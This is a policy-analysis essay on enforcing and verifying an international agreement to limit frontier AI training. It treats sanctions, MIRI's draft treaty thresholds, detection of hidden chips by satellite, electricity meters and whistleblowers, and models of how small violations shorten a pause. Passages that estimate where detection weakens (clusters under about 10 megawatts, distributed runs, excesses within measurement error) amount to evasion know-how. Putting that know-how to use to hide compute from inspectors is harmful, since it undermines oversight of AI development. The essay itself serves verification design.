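Proposals for an AI agreement differ over what should pressure members to comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that members could not use technical means to shut down one another's AI development. Great powers would then lose little materially by violating the agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. These incentives would do little to deter an excess as small as Norland's 45 tonnes.

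*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then escalate. Starting with milder responses is sensible, since nobody would end the agreement over one oversized training run. But unless the parties agree in advance which sanction follows which breach, they will have to argue about it each time, as the mackerel-fishing states do about their shares of the catch.

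In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. They think China would reject a deal that kept it permanently in second place. The threat might get an agreement signed, but it would be harder to use against small breaches afterwards, because the United States would presumably have to give up throttling as its side of the bargain and then partly reinstate it after each breach.

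Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" or a harsher "black list". Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of its risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that an AI pact needs to make cheating detectable and the penalties severe enough that compliance becomes the rational choice. Grey-listing is costly. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was grey-listed.

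However, the task force has never grey-listed the United States or China, and the penalty depends on banks being afraid of losing business with richer countries. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Is a Model for the G7* also notes complaints that the system is slow to react to new kinds of financial crime. A the threat of grey-listing might discourage a small state from hosting a secret data centre, but it would do much less about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

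The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that an effective agreement is out of reach while China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisals, and that nobody could verify one anyway. The point about reprisals fits the record, but the claim about verification is too sweeping. To work, a penalty for small breaches needs only a good enough chance of detection, which depends on what the agreement counts.

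A workable penalty scale could borrow from the EU's fishing rules. Suppose a country uses 10,000 H100-equivalents more than its allowance, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching it. To remove the incentive to cheat, the agreement would have to cut the country's later allowance by more than 33,000, a multiplier of about 3.3. The cut would make up for the extra chips, but the country would keep any model it had already trained on them and any better training methods it had found with that model. The multiplier would therefore have to be higher still, and an independent panel would have to set the amount, as the arbitrators did in the banana dispute.

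Rewards may be easier to enforce than penalties. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has fewer left to withhold as a penalty. But it could release those chips in instalments, as the GEF did with its funding for Russia, and stop if China left questions unanswered. China could do the same with rare earths. However, chips delivered early would help China if it later broke the agreement, whereas a grant to close a CFC factory didn't help the recipient make CFCs.

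Any of these penalties would have to come much faster than most of those in the table. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a rival that has paused needs a year to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the same country would need less than six months if it started two years later. By comparison, Japan took seventeen months just to act against Toshiba Machine.

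## What could leak from an AI agreement, and what inspectors could see

The chance of catching a small violation depends on what an agreement counts, and no international treaty yet sets a numerical limit on AI development. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) governance team, is a useful test case because it contains specific numbers.

### What the draft treaty limits

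The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval.

Governments must also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered cluster can't do much quickly. (These times assume a low-precision number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed.)

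The first register is due within 120 days, but under the schedule in an appendix, governments would find the smallest clusters only by the second year. Many countries could therefore follow that schedule and still be in breach of the registration rule for more than a year.

Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut this number sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips.

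MIRI later found a gap in the draft's rule on clusters. A developer could spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to require registration. The draft already banned this, but an inspector who found one of the clusters would have thought it looked legal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an amendment in April that also requires owners to register any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

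The memory limit works because each cluster normally has to hold a full copy of the model. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and means the run needs five times as many clusters. The limit also covers chips that match the H100's speed but have more memory, such as the H200. An owner could have kept 16 H200s unregistered under the old rule, but only nine under the new one.

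Even with the amendment, the draft leaves room for several kinds of small violation.

| Small violation | Main signals | Where they weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| A training run slightly over a limit | Power readings, rerunning the declared work | When the excess is smaller than the measurement error |
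| Prohibited research presented as permitted | Interviews, auditors, unexpectedly capable models | In teams of a few people |
| Work moved to a non-member | Satellite images, chip exports, intelligence | In small facilities, because no inspector can visit |

### Undeclared chips

Most of the world's AI chips have a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

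An inspector can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified buildings holding only about 15 percent of them, though it searched for just the largest sites.

The draft's limits are absolute numbers, so missing a million chips could matter even though they are only 5 percent of the total. If one in a hundred of the missing chips were H100s in a single hidden building, those 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over a day.

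Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it. It uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket.

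Koopmanschap and Barten admit that one study of four small data centres is weak evidence for a limit of 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state is hiding its chips, the agencies can't fully rule out secret sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The next table combines their findings with the training times and registration dates that Scher and colleagues give.

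| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registration expected by | Most useful signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, interviews |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Informants, some sales records |

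Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as an agreement's thresholds drop, the search for hidden chips will fail first. Monitoring declared chips doesn't get much harder, because inspectors already know where each one is. New chips also remain fairly easy to track, because one company makes nearly all the most advanced processors and only three make the memory they need. But inspectors looking for smaller hidden clusters have to search many more buildings. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

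A hidden stock of chips can't grow if every new chip goes to a monitored site. Inspectors would then be searching for a fixed stock that wears out within several years. They would be much better placed than fisheries inspectors, who face new overcatch every season.

### Electricity meters and random visits

Electricity records may help inspectors find much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same as 20 American homes. That load would be conspicuous in a house and in most businesses. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a similarly steady load.

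Utilities have found hidden sites of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility BC Hydro reduced the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters. This is encouraging, although stolen electricity is easier to notice than electricity that is paid for.

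Meters can't settle every case. About 235,000 American sites use so much electricity that Parshall assumes a 16-chip cluster would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit them. Parshall calculates how many random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The window is two years because a longer run wouldn't be worth starting, since a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. Completing 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 131 clusters, so by the 3*N*/*K* rule inspectors need

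3 × 235,000 ÷ 131 ≈ 5,400 visits,

or 2,700 a year. Parshall's more exact formula gives 2,649, which confirms the headline figure of under 3,000. If inspectors spread the visits evenly, they would have an even chance of finding the first cluster within six months, when the run was only about a quarter done.

That is a manageable number, given that American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But it holds only if inspectors know how large the clusters are and never overlook one. They would need about 6,700 visits a year if they didn't know the size, and about 5,300 if they knew it but recognised a cluster only half the time. They also need meter readings that haven't been falsified. American officials could get these from utilities in the United States, but foreign inspectors would have to trust data from the country they were inspecting. Parshall also leaves out sites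 that generate power off the grid.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times the draft's limit, and smaller runs are much harder to find.

| Size of run (operations) | 16-chip clusters needed | Random visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | about 91,000 |

The last row extends Parshall's formula down to the draft's limit. At 2,649 visits a year, inspectors would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding a run of that size. The memory limit also helps less against smaller runs. If each cluster stays within it, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 298 clusters instead of 131, which more than halves the visits required. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the number of clusters only rises from 13 to 15.

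Inspectors could use faster meters to look for the regular rise and fall in power that training produces. In Parshall's tests, this often worked well close to the cluster. But even one false alarm a day on each of about 200,000 American distribution lines would add up to six million a month, far too many to investigate.

The draft allows at most 20 "challenge inspections" a year in any one country, and only to follow up specific suspicions based on credible information. Even if all 40 inspections allowed over two years were random visits, they would have about a 2 percent chance of finding the 131-cluster run, so national authorities would have to do the random searches. The whole Executive Council must also agree to each challenge inspection, and at first the council consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, which is a serious flaw in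 a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other.

### Whether chips are the right thing to count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the strongest sceptical position is Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

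Scher and colleagues think their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they accept that progress in AI could weaken it. MIRI thinks a secret distributed network is highly unlikely to stay secret. Their case is stronger for very large runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can find some of those chips without controlling every computer. Mueller's objection becomes stronger as runs get smaller. If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and inspectors would need nine times as many visits to find it. The case made by Scher and MIRI therefore depends heavily on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the draft to check.

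### Runs slightly over a limit

Inspectors have a big advantage in a registered cluster because they know where the chips are. For a run that needs approval, they also receive a declaration with the code, the training data and an estimate of the total operations. They can compare it with the cluster's power use and rerun part of the work. Kimpson and colleagues, whom Parshall cites, found that power readings can distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

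Suppose inspectors can estimate the computing power used in a training run with a typical error of 10 percent, and a developer exceeds the approved amount by 5 percent every time. By the detection-time formula, the inspectors would need 16 runs to notice. But the extra computing power would help the developer only about as much as two weeks of improvement in methods at the historical rate. A small excess matters mainly if the parties come to accept it and then raise the limit to match.

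Exemptions could weaken the limit faster than cheating. The draft lets its technical body approve runs above the ban for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exemptions are sensible, since a total ban would give up large benefits. But exempted runs would be lawful, so a count of violations would miss any erosion they caused.

The monitoring technology is also unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how developers use thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, or sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem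 they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical checks until much more research is done.

### Research and algorithms

A better training method can begin as one person's idea on a whiteboard, so there may be nothing for a satellite or power meter to measure. The draft agreement relies instead on interviews, records of where researchers work, and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI.

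The boundary between permitted and prohibited research is also unclear. The draft encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, and restricts work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Suppose a team finds a way to train a drug-discovery model on a tenth of the usual data. If the same method works for language models, the team has done both kinds of research, perhaps without intending to. A government could defend much prohibited work by calling it application research, much as a duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" leaves room for excuses.

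The draft provides something like an atmospheric measurement for research, because its technical body can test models from approved training runs. If models trained with 10²³ operations keep getting better, methods are improving somewhere, whatever governments report. The tests wouldn't show who was responsible, and they would miss a method that its inventors kept out of approved runs. An unfamiliar technique in a training run would be better evidence, because inspectors could ask the developer where it came from.

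### Work moved to non-members

A company barred from an activity in a member state might carry it out in a country that never joined. To prevent this, the draft includes a presumption against chip sales to non-members. It also forbids members to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research, so a government remains responsible for its part of a project spread over several countries.

Inspectors would see much less in countries that haven't joined. Satellites could still photograph large data centres there without permission, but getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility, and non-members have no duty to register clusters or admit inspectors. The draft encourages members to share intelligence about non-members but doesn't oblige them to. For smaller sites, inspectors would have mostly export records and informants. Their estimates might be rough, judging by the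 tuna commission, which relies on a statistical model to estimate the catch of non-members.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal all four kinds of violation, including those that leave no physical trace. The draft protects informants and their families from retaliation, offers them asylum, and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. It doesn't promise payment, since governments might see payment as a bribe for their citizens to betray them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

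The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 95 percent for a project of 300 people and 5 percent for a project of five. MIRI argues that a secret distributed network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that somebody would surely talk. That number of sites fits Parshall's estimate for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but a run of 10²⁶ needs a few hundred sites at most, and therefore far fewer people.

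A whistleblower can remove the attribution lag, but one may not come forward for years, and somebody still has to act on the information. The Soviet biological weapons programme went about fifteen years without an inside witness, and Japan's trade ministry did not believe the informant in the Toshiba case.

### Transparency and secrets

The evidence that would best show compliance includes the things companies and governments most want to protect. For any run above 10²² operations, the draft agreement requires developers to give inspectors access to all their training code and data. Inspectors work under supervision and can't take storage devices away, but they can remember what they read. An American company would have to show its methods to Chinese officials, who could also delay the run by withholding approval. Chinese companies would face the same risks from American officials.

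The draft treaty lets sensitive sites, such as military data centres, rely more on automated monitoring and restrict foreign inspectors' access. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but it reduces scrutiny in the places where a government could most easily hide a project. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so its confidentiality rules protect the two leading AI powers' secrets from other countries but not from each other.

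Baker and colleagues hope to avoid much of this problem by using equipment that both sides have examined to check a cluster's work and reveal little beyond whether it complied. They also want to monitor only very large computing projects, partly because verification can concentrate information and power. That would protect privacy, but it would leave mostly informants and intelligence agencies to detect small violations. Searches for small clusters could also affect people with no connection to AI. For instance, a search for cannabis growers led to a lawsuit after Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity.

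The register itself is sensitive because it would show rivals where a country keeps its computing power. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to use military force against facilities being used to develop superintelligence, and it presents the fact that chips in known places are easier to disable as an advantage. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to leave some clusters off the register, even if it never meant to train anything on them.

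## How long an AI agreement could withstand small violations

Computing clusters that a government hides but never uses do no direct harm. Illegal CFC emissions add up in the atmosphere, so twenty small emitters do as much damage as one large emitter releasing the same total. The danger from hidden clusters doesn't add up this way unless somebody pools them, so twenty separate clusters are only about as dangerous as the largest of them.

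### Whether small AI violations add up

If twenty countries each hid 1,000 H100-equivalents, each would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations alone, but together they would need about two months. To link their chips, though, rival governments would have to admit their violations to one another, and the linking itself is hard. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

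A buyer can pool hidden chips without the sellers conspiring. The brokers who sent Nvidia chips to China didn't have to know about one another for their shipments to end up in the same country. A government or a large company could buy up small hidden stocks at home in the same way. Hidden chips can therefore add up within a country or along a smuggling route, but they don't add up across the world as CFCs do.

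Better training methods spread more like a gas. Suppose ten teams break the research restrictions, and each finds a method that saves 10 percent of the compute. If all ten methods leak and work together, a training run needs only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the compute it needed before. Everyone gets that saving, including the states that complied. (In practice some of the methods would overlap.)

People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether keeping research secret would help. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a slowdown, one reader argues that limits on large clusters won't be enough while researchers can still publish, because somebody may find a method that works on modest hardware. The reader would station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories and make leaks a serious crime. Another reader points out that both governments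 would then know the method and could use it in secret. Secrecy might still keep the method from everyone else, but it would do little for trust between the two countries that matter most.

### A simple model of hidden chips

Suppose chips leak into one hidden project at a steady 2,000 H100-equivalents a year. At the start, training a dangerous system takes 100,000 of them. (Running for three months, that many chips perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations.) Better methods cut this requirement threefold every year. After *t* years, the project has enough chips when

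2,000 × *t* = 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

After one year the project has 2,000 chips and needs 33,000. After two years it has 4,000 and needs 11,000, and after three it has 6,000 and needs 3,700. It first has enough after about 2.7 years, with some 5,300 chips.

These numbers are invented, but they show which of them matters most. If the requirement stayed at 100,000, the same leak would take fifty years to meet it. Halving the leak moves the crossing only from 2.7 years to 3.1, and cutting the leak by nine tenths moves it to 4.3. Slowing the fall in the requirement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year moves it to 5.5 years, with no improvement in catching smugglers at all. (The rate of 1.5 is the one Parshall assumes under a treaty like MIRI's, against threefold today.)

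Even removing every hidden chip would delay the project only briefly. If inspectors found them all after two years and the leak then resumed at the old rate, the project would have enough chips after 3.3 years. It would start again from nothing, but by then it would need far fewer.

Chips also fail. If the hidden ones last five years on average, the project's stock after *t* years is

10,000 × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/5))

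and it can never exceed 10,000, because at that point chips break as fast as new ones arrive. With a threefold fall in the requirement, this moves the crossing from 2.7 years to only 2.9, since most of the chips are still new. With a 1.5-fold fall, it moves from 5.5 to 6.5.

### How fast the requirement is falling

The model needs an estimate of how quickly it gets cheaper to train a system of a given ability, but many published figures are for the price of using a finished one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. The price of use affects how many copies of a dangerous system a hidden project could run, but not how many chips it needs to train one. The two rates are easy to confuse because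 the numbers can be similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of three- to fourfold a year together, and one of them is the threefold figure for using models.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for training falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar ability and finds a median of about tenfold, with a spread from 2 to 400, but it calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also has a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates roughly sixtyfold, which would halve the requirement every two months.

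*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a low-end figure of about 9 percent a year for efficiency gains that don't depend on the scale of training. The figure comes from experiments with older model designs, which account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 of that gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger.

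The next table puts these rates into the model, with the same leak of 2,000 chips a year.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Source of the rate | Years until the project has enough chips | If chips last five years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Gains that don't depend on scale (Tadepalli) | 14 | 27 |
| 1.5-fold | Assumed under a treaty (Parshall) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 2-fold | Low end of *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.7 | 4.1 |
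| 3-fold | Rate in the example above | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 6-fold | High end of *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | Best guess of Epoch AI | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | High estimate from MIRI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fastest rates probably don't apply to a world with a working agreement. They describe how little compute developers need to match an ability that somebody has already reached, which they do partly by training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute. A project trying to develop a new ability has no larger model to copy.

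The dependence of algorithmic progress on scale also suggests that it would be slower under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. In training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from hardware over the same period. If an agreement holds training runs at a fixed size, developers lose much of the gain that came from making them bigger.

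But this evidence is thin. The experiments used tiny models, so applying their results to full-size ones means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the progress. A team can improve its data without a large cluster, and an inspector would have trouble telling that work from ordinary data cleaning. A 1.5- to threefold fall each year under an agreement seems a reasonable guess if the research restrictions hold. If they don't, the fall could be around tenfold.

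If that guess is right, the parties would have about three to six years to find and stop the leak. Only the SA-5 dispute, among the nine violations in the historical table, ended within three years. The Toshiba case took about four and a half years.

### Gan's agreement clock

The danger described so far comes from a cheater's growing stock of chips. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the parties run short of time even if nobody cheats for the first two years.

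The follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch up with a leader that has paused. Its progress slows because about four fifths of it initially comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

Now suppose both countries pause work on making their systems more capable but keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. It therefore quadruples every year, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips to work with and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

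Inspectors therefore have to get faster. If they find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is

1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

With the payoffs described earlier (2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating without being caught, 1.0 for racing), this chance must be at least 32 percent to remove the temptation to cheat. That requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The table shows how quickly, on average, inspectors would have to find a secret programme.

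| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

Faster inspection costs more, and in the example each country pays 27 × *m*, in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months long. It becomes shorter than that at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

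In the example, which assumes a 36-month pause, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The calculation doesn't apply after that, because the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't start at all. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

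The assumed growth of compute is plausible for today. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months, and OpenAI's at threefold. A pause might well discourage investment and slow this growth, which Gan treats as fixed.

Gan says that no evidence guides the payoffs assigned to survival and strategic control, and the date of 18.9 months depends on them. It also depends on how far apart the two countries are in ability. A follower that did more of its own research and less copying would catch up faster. If copying supplied 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, cooperation would last only until month 2.5. If the two countries were equal in ability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, and an agreement would work only if a small lead weren't worth much.

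A government also weakens its threat to restart the race if it convinces its rival that it is terrified of one. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is about 80 percent in the scenario that supplies many of Gan's other inputs. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to stay paused than join the race. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made racing less deadly, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

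Gan models breakout rather than erosion, but the same equations can be used to estimate roughly how far a small violation brings the deadline forward. A follower with 10 percent more chips than it declared is in the position an honest one would reach about 25 days later in the pause, so the deadline moves from month 18.9 to about month 18.1. If the follower has secretly doubled its chips, the deadline moves to month 12.9. In this model, a small excess therefore does much less damage than the compute growth that the agreement allows.

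### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted dire outcomes from AI, published a recommendation called "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

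A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because that example starts the pause at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine learning engineering but not the work of top scientists. The example also isn't an independent check on Plan A, since Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Still, anyone proposing a five-year pause needs some reason to expect that monitoring will become much cheaper or better during it.

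In the leakage model, a hidden project needs at least five years only if the compute it requires falls by less than about 1.6-fold a year, or 1.7-fold if chips last five years on average. Plan A tries to hold back better algorithms, and most of the progress under it comes from additional compute, as a reader notes in the discussion of the plan.

That choice makes sense as a guard against leaks, but it makes Gan's problem worse because the growing stock of chips shortens the window. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes an economy that roughly doubles every year even during Plan A's slowdown. The plan also makes research public, which should narrow the gap between the two countries and leave each with less time to respond.

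A contributor to the project prefers the reverse, heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, though more slowly than now. If the number of chips stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stay at twelve months. But the requirement would keep falling, so hidden chips would matter more each year. An agreement that held back both chips and algorithms would be safer on both counts but would give up more of the benefits of AI than either version.

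*A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) gives two reasons why the plan's supporters don't want a permanent pause: it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that somebody would secretly develop superintelligence.

### Lower limits, renewal dates and exit clauses

The most direct way to offset better training methods is to lower the limits as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the threshold for banned training runs in MIRI's draft would have to drop from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² after three years, and the registration threshold from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. The register would then have to include the computers of ordinary engineers and scientists, and inspectors would have to find clusters far too small to detect by satellite.

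Negotiators would also have to choose how fast the limit falls. A limit that halves each year would be an eighth of the original after three years, while one that falls tenfold each year would be a thousandth. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the right one, so a fixed schedule could easily ban harmless work or permit dangerous training runs. The parties could instead adjust the limit based on tests of newly trained models, but then they would argue every year about what the results meant.

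Inspection standards would also have to tighten. In Gan's example, detecting a secret programme within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later the follower can catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who still took ten months would be too late, even though they met the original standard.

The parties have to review these numbers at a renewal date. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The end of the term is easy to verify because nobody can dispute the date. In Gan's example, an 18-month pause would end just before cooperation stopped being worthwhile. A fixed end also discourages cheating in the last few months, because a cheater gains little by starting shortly before everyone else restarts.

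However, if the agreement has a fixed term, developers who expect it to lapse will spend the last part of the term preparing to race, and companies will know when to lobby. Renewal doesn't restore the original conditions, because the chips installed during the first term are still there. A pause that achieves little could even leave the parties worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) warns that they may have used up their lead and their political support, while the world would have more compute, making the next phase faster.

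The draft by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development can proceed without the risks the draft describes. That condition suits the agreement's purpose better than an end date, but somebody has to decide when it is met. Finke considers a council of experts and notes that governments might not accept its judgment on something so important. Companies would also work to satisfy whatever test the council set, whether or not that made their systems safe. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, including the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

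Most of these treaties let a single state leave. An agreement without an exit clause might attract fewer members and give an unhappy member a reason to cheat, so including one can prevent some violations. Exit clauses can also start new disputes. For example, the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, so that members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside it suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. The length is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 international agreements.

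Four months may still be too long for the members who stay. By month 24 of Gan's example, a country could advance in secret for two months, give notice, and catch up before the four months were over, if the others waited until it had formally left to restart their own work. A shorter notice period would give them even less warning of an honest withdrawal. The clause could instead let the other members restart as soon as one gives notice, and require the departing country to admit inspectors until its last day. But a notice given only as a bargaining threat could then end the pause.
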